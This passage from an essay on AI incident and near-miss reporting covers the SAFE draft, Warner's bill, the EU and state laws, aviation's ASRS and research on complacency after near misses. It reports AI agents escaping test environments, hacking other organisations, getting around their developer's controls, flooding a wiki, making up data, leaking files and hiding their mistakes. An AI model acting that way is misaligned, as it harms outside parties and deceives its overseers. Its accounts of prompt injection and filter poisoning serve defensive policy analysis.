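Members would have to preserve much the same evidence as a good incident record contains, including prompts, tool calls, credentials, software versions and a timeline. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an unsigned commentary, argues that such a list determines which incidents exist, because institutions can't see an event that leaves none of this evidence. That is overstated for breaches, where the victim often has its own logs, as Hugging Face did, but much closer to the truth for near misses, which usually leave evidence only with the company that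 was attacked.

### What has happened to SAFE since

On 2 September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the governance of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. SAFE was still a draft that month, and the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments.

The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has joined the alliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger of people turning freely downloadable models into weapons, and called for compulsory safety tests of all models instead. He objected to the alliance's enthusiasm for open models, not to incident reports. Still, neither company would owe SAFE a report, even though, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, both companies' models had escaped their test environments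 and hacked other organisations.

SAFE would have little power over its members. The Linux Foundation describes the aim as learning rather than blame or enforcement, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". A member that did not report a near miss would risk its reputation within the alliance only if others found out.

### Other places to send a report

Three existing channels serve different people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, runs an exchange for companies that have signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* says these companies share vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities unique to the most advanced models, with an emphasis on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. A failed attempt to steal a model's weights would fit this exchange well. An ordinary company whose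 mail assistant nearly leaked a customer list can't take part, and its report would be of limited interest to the participants.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in 2024, suits that company better. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE passes an anonymised version to a trusted group of organisations. In return, those who submit reports can be considered for membership of the group.

FLARE-AI is for outside researchers. They can attack a product but rarely see the company's logs, so they will mostly report vulnerabilities and demonstrations. Occasionally an outsider finds traces of somebody else's failed attack. Michael Bargury found traces of the Amazon Q attack in GitHub's public records, which was possible only because the attacker had worked in public.

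None of these channels gives a company a strong reason to report a near miss that it would prefer to forget.

### What the law requires

Most reporting laws begin with harm, and a near miss by definition falls short of it.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Operators in important sectors | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
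| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days, less for deaths and for damage to critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
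| New York, RAISE Act | The largest such developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

NIS2 is the only one of these laws that explicitly covers near misses. Article 30 lets organisations report them voluntarily, and a voluntary report must not create additional obligations for the reporter. If the service's integrity was compromised when the mail assistant briefly followed a stranger's instructions, and the incident could have caused severe financial loss, a company in one of the directive's sectors might have to send a warning within a day. The company could choose not to report the incident if the service's integrity wasn't compromised.

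Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights law, so near misses don't qualify. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, will also have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

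The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. A developer would not normally have to report an attempted theft that got past two defences and was stopped by the third.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring reports of events that hurt nobody. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual injury or harm. In the fourth, a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This kind concerns the model's conduct, so an outside attacker's failed attempt wouldn't count. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also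 uses the term "critical safety incident" and probably excludes such attempts too.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. California's fourth category may not apply even though the agents got around OpenAI's controls, because exploiting a flaw in a package service isn't obviously deception. The model behind most of the intrusion was never meant for public release, and Axios also found that the White House's framework for advanced models, as it stood in September 2026, had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release.

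### A bill that would accept near misses

Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, but Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on the subject in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would have NIST collect voluntary, confidential reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics, and build a public database from them. NIST would also give all reports of the same incident one identifier, which would solve the problem of duplicates in that database.

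The bill's definition of a security incident includes events that cause no harm. An event qualifies if it "materially increases" either the risk of somebody extracting information about an AI system without permission or the ability to manipulate a system to undermine its security.

This phrase fits near misses slightly awkwardly, because they often reveal a risk without increasing it. The false note in the mail assistant's memory made a later attack easier, so it would count. The email that the sending rule stopped exposed an existing weakness, and a literal reader could say that it didn't increase risk. NIST would have 180 days to publish guidance on the phrase, and could resolve this by counting the discovery that attackers know about a weakness as an increase in risk.

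### Compulsory or voluntary

In their study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim discuss both compulsory reports above a threshold and voluntary channels alongside them. Legislators leave near misses to voluntary channels because compulsory reporting is easier to enforce when the threshold is harm, which outsiders can often see. If a company hides a breach, its customers may notice, and the regulator can then punish the company for not reporting it.

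A duty to report every near miss would be hard to enforce, because hardly anyone outside a company can see its near misses. It could also penalise companies that monitor carefully. Suppose two companies each have 100 near misses in a year, and one keeps thorough logs and finds 80 of them while the other finds 10. The first company would have to file eight times as many reports and would look more vulnerable, so its managers may well decide to put less effort into detection.

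A narrower reporting duty could avoid some of these problems. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to notify a government agency of any event, including a near miss, that undermines a claim in its written national security case. Because the claims are already written down, there is less room to argue afterwards about which events had to be reported.

The drawback is that the agency would then help decide how the developer must change its security procedures. A developer with a doubtful case knows that reporting it may lead to costly orders, while staying quiet probably won't. Wei and Heim treat the difference between regulators and other agencies as a design question for this sort of reason. The power to demand repairs may be worth losing some doubtful reports when the danger is an attack on a power grid, but it almost certainly isn't for mail assistants.

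An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* favours a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, with near misses and operational failures reported voluntarily. That seems the right division for most companies, provided the system gives them a reason to make voluntary reports.

### What aviation offers its reporters

SAFE is modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots and other aviation workers use to report hazards and their own mistakes. According to TinyFish, the reports go to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't punish anyone. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying strip to the reporter as proof of filing. The FAA then waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Over several decades the system has received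 more than a million reports, and no reporter's identity has leaked.

The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. It removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still find that a violation took place. ASRS is useful mainly for its reports of events that fell short of an accident, so the Linux Foundation is wrong to call it a system for responding to flight accidents.

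Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, and these make it easier to see what SAFE has copied.

| Dimension | ASRS | SAFE draft | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and shared defences | Tracking incidents and risks |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA | Member organisations to the exchange | Almost any organisation to NIST |
| Type of incident | Aviation hazards and errors | Unauthorised access, leaks and probing by AI systems | AI security and safety incidents |
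| How far the risk went | Short of an accident | Incidents and some near misses | Any material increase in risk |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Members' agreement | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | A principle, not yet a procedure | No names without consent |
| After the report | Analysis and warnings | Tests, rules and guidance | Public database |

The biggest difference, which the table doesn't show, is legal protection. A pilot who reports a mistake gains protection from the FAA, which could otherwise fine her or suspend her licence. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* criticises SAFE for having no legal protection of any kind, and quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". This is accurate but a little unfair as a criticism, because a private alliance has no fines to waive and can't stop anyone from suing. Only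 legislators could give SAFE's members the protection that the FAA gives pilots.

TinyFish also objects that reports would go to the alliance and not to an independent body. The move to the Linux Foundation partly addresses this, and the draft calls for independent governance. Still, the exchange would serve companies that compete with each other, whereas NASA, which runs aviation's incident reporting system, doesn't compete with the airlines.

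The analogy is also imperfect because SAFE would combine voluntary, confidential reporting like that of ASRS with detailed recordings like those from a flight recorder. ASRS relies on people's written accounts, while flight recorders belong to accident investigation, a separate system with its own legal powers. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. Such recordings would give investigators far better evidence than a pilot's recollection, but a company has much more to fear from handing over a full recording than from submitting a written account.

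### Reasons for silence

TinyFish stresses that liability discourages reporting. An opponent's lawyer can demand in court the evidence that a company preserves for SAFE. A near miss carries little immediate legal risk, since nobody has suffered a loss to sue over. The risk is greater if a similar attack succeeds the following year, because the report proves that the company knew about the weakness, and any repair it put off will look like negligence.

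Warner's bill would exempt reports to NIST from public records laws, and sending one wouldn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. But the bill's reporting section provides no immunity from lawsuits, and courts could still order a company to hand over its own logs.

Concern for reputation can also discourage or encourage disclosure, as OpenAI's record in September 2026 shows. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found on DSEwiki, a German software wiki to which OpenAI's agents had written. The wiki had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It published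 the framework on 16 September, with six further incidents from the previous six months. According to Wheatley, these included cases of agents making up data, moving files onto the public internet and hiding their mistakes.

These failures involved OpenAI's own agents rather than outside attackers, but the incentives are similar. The silence lasted until outsiders found the posts, which the wiki's edit history made possible, and then the silence became a second embarrassment. A near miss inside a company's mail system leaves no public history, so a manager who expects to keep it secret usually can.

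Cost and the lack of visible harm also discourage reporting. Suppose that reporting the mail assistant's near miss takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of the report leaking and costing the company $500,000 in lost business. The expected cost is $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000. If the report is worth $500 to the company itself and $300 to each of 200 other companies with similar assistants, its total value is $60,500. The report is well worth making for the companies as a group, but the one that makes it loses $6,500.

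With the same invented figures, confidentiality that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1 per cent lowers the cost of reporting to $2,500, which is still more than the $500 the company gets back. Adding a short form that takes two hours lowers it to $700. The simplest way to make up the remaining $200 is to give members access to other companies' reports on condition that they contribute their own. Anonymity alone probably won't be enough, and neither will an appeal to the common good.

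Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, is more optimistic. He told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Security teams already exchange a lot of information about attackers, such as lists of hostile internet addresses, but reporting a near miss is more embarrassing because it partly describes the reporter's own failed defences. Soriano is also likely to hear mainly from people who were already inclined to join.

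### What publication could teach attackers

A company may also have a good reason to keep quiet, because a report of a near miss can show attackers how to succeed. The record of the mail assistant's near miss states that the sending rule would not have stopped the customer list if the list had been in the text of the message. On 14 May, before the repair, an attacker could have used that information to steal the list. The same method might work for years against other companies that use the same rule.

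The usual reply is to delay publication until the flaw is fixed. Wiz, for example, waited until months after AWS had corrected the filter to publish its method for taking over an AWS repository. Delay works well when a supplier can fix a specific flaw for everyone, but it works badly for a language model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, which has no complete fix.

Delay is also risky, because other attackers may find the same trick. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a week, it reaches about 36 per cent over SAFE's 30 days. Companies with the same weakness would spend the month exposed without knowing it. The sensible course is to warn them privately at once, with enough detail for them to protect themselves, and publish later.

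Anonymity protects the reporter more than the potential victims, and it is weaker in AI than in aviation. An unnamed pilot who misread an altimeter could be any of thousands of people, while an unnamed developer whose unreleased model escaped through a package service could be one of very few. Warner's bill would anonymise "those affected" by an incident, which may not include the developer. Because the field is small, NIST or SAFE would do better to combine several similar cases into one account, even if readers lose some detail.

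Sharing a report with only a limited group preserves its detail, but leaks become harder to prevent as the group grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with six recipients and about 70 per cent with 120, roughly the size of the SAFE alliance. A large exchange also can't easily be sure that every member is honest. So the full text of an attack should go only to the supplier and a few analysts, and the other members should get a test or a detection rule.

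A clever attacker can learn something about what defenders look for even from a detection rule. But the attacker in a near miss wrote the attack and watched it fail, so they already know most of what the report contains, while other defenders know none of it. Secrecy is therefore most useful for what the attacker couldn't see, above all why the last defence held and what would have defeated it.

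## Does recording near misses prevent later breaches?

Records of near misses have helped stop particular attacks, but good evidence that they lower the total number of breaches is hard to find, even in industries that have kept such records for decades.

The usual argument is that near misses are more common than breaches, cost less to study and have the same causes, so a company that studies them can fix a weakness before anyone uses it to do serious harm. This also requires people to respond to a near miss by fixing something, but experiments suggest that they often relax instead.

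### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents warn of large ones comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. He concluded that a company with fewer minor accidents would have fewer major ones. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle and relied on it for the next 80 years. In 1966 Frank Bird used 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies to produce his own version, with 600 near misses for every serious injury.

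Near misses are probably more common than serious accidents in most workplaces, but the ratio varies widely. British figures from the mid-1990s show about 13 minor injuries for each major one, less than half of Heinrich's 29. A 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because his files have been lost. Bird's depend on how many near misses workers reported.

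For attacks, the ratio depends on the defences. The mail company had 99 near misses for every breach when its three layers failed independently, but only about 4 when they shared a weakness. A company that used another company's ratio to estimate its breaches from its near misses could easily be wrong by a factor of 25.

### Do near misses and breaches have the same causes?

The more serious objection to Heinrich is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. For example, handrails prevent sprained ankles but not explosions. Anderson and Denkl claimed in a 2010 report on the oil and gas industry that deaths had stopped falling over the previous five to eight years, although minor accidents had fallen considerably. They blamed supervisors' attention to common, less serious risks.

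With attacks, the definition of a near miss makes this problem worse, because attacks that nothing can stop never appear in near-miss records. In the mail company's shared-weakness version, messages that looked like routine supplier requests caused 200 of the 204 breaches and none of the 796 near misses. The company could have fixed every fault the near misses revealed and still prevented only about four breaches, unless one of the repairs also worked against the supplier messages.

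That is an extreme case. If the employee who approves outgoing mail had caught even 5 per cent of the supplier messages, the records would include 10 near misses of this kind among about 800. Those 10 would be by far the most valuable, but a team that read 50 records at random would miss all of them more than half the time. If the team instead drew its 50 from the roughly 150 that reached the employee, the chance of missing all 10 would be under 2 per cent. The benefit of keeping records therefore depends heavily on which ones people read.

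Cost matters for the same reason. A near miss costs less to handle than a breach because there are no customers to compensate and no stolen data to trace, but near misses are much more common. In the invented example, reporting the mail assistant's near miss cost $2,000. At that rate, 800 reports would cost $1.6 million. If a breach costs $1 million, the work pays for itself only if it prevents at least one breach for every 500 near misses studied. That seems achievable for the deepest near misses but unlikely for the rest.

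### People who treat a near miss as a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from events in which only chance prevented a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager who failed.

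The second set of studies looked at people's own decisions. In one experiment, participants planned a vehicle's daily operations on an imaginary space mission, using estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged. According to the study's online companion, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Such information led people to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

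Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified. Suppose the mail company thinks it equally likely that its approval step misses 5 per cent or 59 per cent of the attacks that reach it, an average of 32 per cent. The employee then stops one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the true figure is 5 per cent rises from 50 to about 70 per cent, and the average falls to about 21 per cent. This is reassuring about the approval step, but worrying about the filter and the model, which the attack got past. If only luck stopped the attack, as in the Amazon Q case, the near miss gives no reason to feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley's near misses were also due to luck.

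Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin studied how people react to information about earlier near misses in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). According to a press release on Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after a near miss.

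How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to make riskier decisions, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged them to take precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls near misses "resilient" when they make a system look strong and "vulnerable" when they show how nearly it failed.

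A later paper by the same researchers, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), helps explain why. People who read about a harmless near miss before a hurricane were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, or people who had no information about near misses. They had become more optimistic, though their general willingness to take risks had not changed. A record that makes a near miss seem harmless could therefore be worse than no record.

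### Evidence against the effect

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found no such complacency when real money was at stake. (This is Timo Heinrich, not the Heinrich of the triangle.) Their 160 participants played 18 rounds with a roulette wheel of 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units of experimental money. A near-loss was a spin that stopped right beside the losing field. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid participants based on its result.

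A near-loss did not significantly change the price participants chose when they valued insurance individually. When they traded insurance with each other, buyers raised their bids by 0.256 units after a near-loss, roughly a tenth of the average bid. Buyers became slightly more careful, perhaps because they expected the other participants to become more careful too.

Heinrich and colleagues point out that the studies from 2008 and 2012 relied on hypothetical scenarios. This may be partly unfair to the 2008 study, since its online companion describes payoffs to students. A roulette wheel is also a poor model of a cyberattack. The players knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new from a near-loss, and each saw only two near-losses on average.

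Evidence from real hurricanes is mixed as well. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's finding that these unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year. But Heinrich and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rosoff, Cui and John in which people reacted to near misses in imaginary cyberattacks much as participants had in the space mission experiments. Complacency is probably a real danger, but it may not always be large or affect everyone.

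### How to word a record

Two accurate descriptions of the same event can invite opposite reactions.

| Event | Wording that invites relief | Wording that shows the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | The sending rule blocked the message, and no data left the company | The assistant tried to send the customer list to a stranger. The rule would not have stopped it if the list had been in the message text |
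| Amazon Q | The attack affected no customer resources | AWS sent customers code meant to wipe their computers, and the attacker's own mistake stopped it |
| Approval step off for a week | No attack got through | For a week, each attack was 20 times as likely to succeed as usual |

The wording on the right is better mainly because it tells the reader what would have had to be different for the attack to succeed. Engineers also need to know this before repairing anything. The explanation belongs in the first sentence or two, since busy managers may read no further.

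Describing every failed attack as a near disaster would be a mistake, because readers who see the same alarm in every record will learn to ignore it. An email that got past one filter but still had two tested layers ahead of it was not close to succeeding. Recording how many layers were left and whether luck played a part keeps the description accurate. Dillon warns that costs and probabilities alone may not move people to act, so the number of layers should come with a short account of what nearly happened.

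These experiments used stories about hurricanes and space missions, and engineers reading incident records may react differently, but careful wording takes very little effort. A company should also be careful about praising a team because no data leaked, since participants in the 2008 study readily rewarded a lucky manager.

### Aviation and hospitals

Aviation provides the clearest example of the harm that can result when a near miss isn't shared. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The US set up its confidential aviation reporting system in 1976, partly in response.

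Here the near miss and the disaster clearly had the same cause, and a shared report could well have saved the second aircraft. It is much harder to show what the reporting system has achieved since then. Fatal accidents have become far rarer, but airlines also adopted ground-proximity alarms, collision warnings and better simulators over the same period. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure either, because people choose whether to report. A rise may mean more danger, more honesty or a shorter reporting form. Likewise, a hospital ward with twice as many reports of medication errors as another may have nurses who trust their manager more.

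Experience in these fields therefore shows that people will report near misses if the conditions are right, and that individual reports can reveal serious hazards. It doesn't show whether the reports reduced accidents, because other things changed too. In BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen, who has studied safety at NASA, calls finding a deficiency before a disaster "the gold standard", but adds that many improvements have come only after disasters.

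### Proposals and cases from computer security

Security researchers have long wanted to copy aviation's near-miss reporting. *That Was Close!* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a Cyber Safety Reporting System to collect near misses, and examines how fear of lawsuits and regulators discourages companies from sharing them. In *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (CircleID, 2017), Steven Bellovin explains that they chose near misses partly because computer networks are harder to anonymize than aircraft landing at a busy airport. A company reveals less by reporting an attempted intrusion than a successful one.

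In a comment to a US government agency, Bellovin and Shostack also suggest that rewards for near-miss reports could transform what is known about which defences work. A near-miss report shows which defence stopped the attack as well as which ones failed, while a breach report shows only the failures. This benefit doesn't require minor and major events to have the same causes, so the criticism of Heinrich doesn't apply to it.

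The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2021) came out of a four-month workshop in which more than 70 experts discussed a "Cyber NTSB". The name refers to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The first call for such a body dates from 1991, and by 2021 thirty years of proposals had produced little whose effects could be measured.

The best evidence available comes from individual cases, and it is mixed. Lockheed Martin's record of one failed email helped it catch a more dangerous one weeks later. But AWS's repairs after the Amazon Q attack left a gap that Wiz's researchers used, and what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 didn't prevent the Hugging Face breach in July.

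In a similar case, the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one security company apparently made the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley describe and treated a near miss as a success. The attackers had hidden a back door in updates to software that thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. The company stopped the intruders on its own network, traced the problem to its SolarWinds server and later celebrated the success in a blog post. If it had investigated further or told more people at the time, others might have discovered the campaign sooner.

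These cases suggest that records help when somebody turns them into a specific check or repair and tells everyone who has the same weakness. The cases can't show how often that happens, because people tend to write up the most dramatic examples.

A proper trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have a breach each year, and that keeping good records would cut this to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 3,200 companies with records and 3,200 without. Comparing each company before and after would be misleading, because companies often start new safety programmes after an unusually bad year. A company that averages two breaches a year but has five in one year will probably have fewer the next, even if it changes nothing.

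### How many practitioners have seen an attack?

Builders of machine learning systems can learn from near misses only if attacks happen and somebody notices them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning attacks occur in practice. They also cite a study in which 15 interviews revealed only rudimentary attacks, and another in which 83 participants showed little awareness of security overall. People with little awareness of attacks will probably miss some, so a low number of sightings doesn't mean attacks are rare.

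Exposure was one of the factors strongly associated with how many protective measures an organisation had. This fits the idea that experience leads to better defences, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the exposure or the measures came first, or whether the measures prevented anything.

Newer surveys don't add much precision. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) had 12 participants. Even if none of 12 randomly chosen practitioners had ever seen an attack, the true share who had could be as high as 22 per cent. *SoK* (2024) surveyed 106 American healthcare professionals from an online panel and asked them to describe any security incidents involving AI. The larger sample is more useful, but a nurse or doctor could hardly tell a poisoned model from one that was merely wrong.

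Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers prefer simple methods, and Pustozerova and colleagues later found the same. This is mildly encouraging for record keepers, because a near miss that began with a stolen password or a badly protected token has a familiar remedy that will work whichever model the company uses. A team that records only attacks on the model itself will therefore leave out many of its most useful near misses.

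### Lessons that expire

Even a correct lesson may lose value as attackers adapt. Suppose a repair stops a method that would have caused 10 breaches a year, and 70 per cent of the attackers switch to another method that works just as well. The repair then prevents only three breaches a year. The benefit is greatest when changing methods is difficult, or when the repair also blocks the obvious alternatives.

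Developers also replace models quickly, and a lesson about one model's behaviour may not apply to the next. If a company replaces its model every *T* months, needs *d* months to investigate and repair a weakness, and has near misses at random times, each repair protects the current model for an average of (*T* − *d*)² / 2*T* months. If *d* is longer than *T*, the company always replaces the model before finishing the repair. With a two-month delay, the average is about 40 days for a company that replaces its model every six months and about five days for one that does so every three months.

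This applies only to repairs that depend on the model. The mail company's extended sending rule would still protect it however many times the model was replaced, and so would a token with fewer permissions. Companies can also save the original attack and test each new model against it before release, though a pass would show only that the old attack no longer works.

Developers can also train a system directly on near misses, without anyone having to read the records. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that self-driving software learned better from crashes and near misses together than from crashes alone. In simulation, near misses were a thousand times more common than crashes and included examples of the vehicle getting out of danger. On a test track, the approach improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent, though that figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from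 the near misses.

This is probably the strongest evidence that near misses can make a machine learning system safer, but it concerns accidents, and other drivers don't stage near misses to corrupt a car's training. If the mail company trained its filter on failed attacks, an attacker could send emails designed to fail and corrupt the filter's training, much as spammers tried to do with Gmail. The company would need to check each example before using it.
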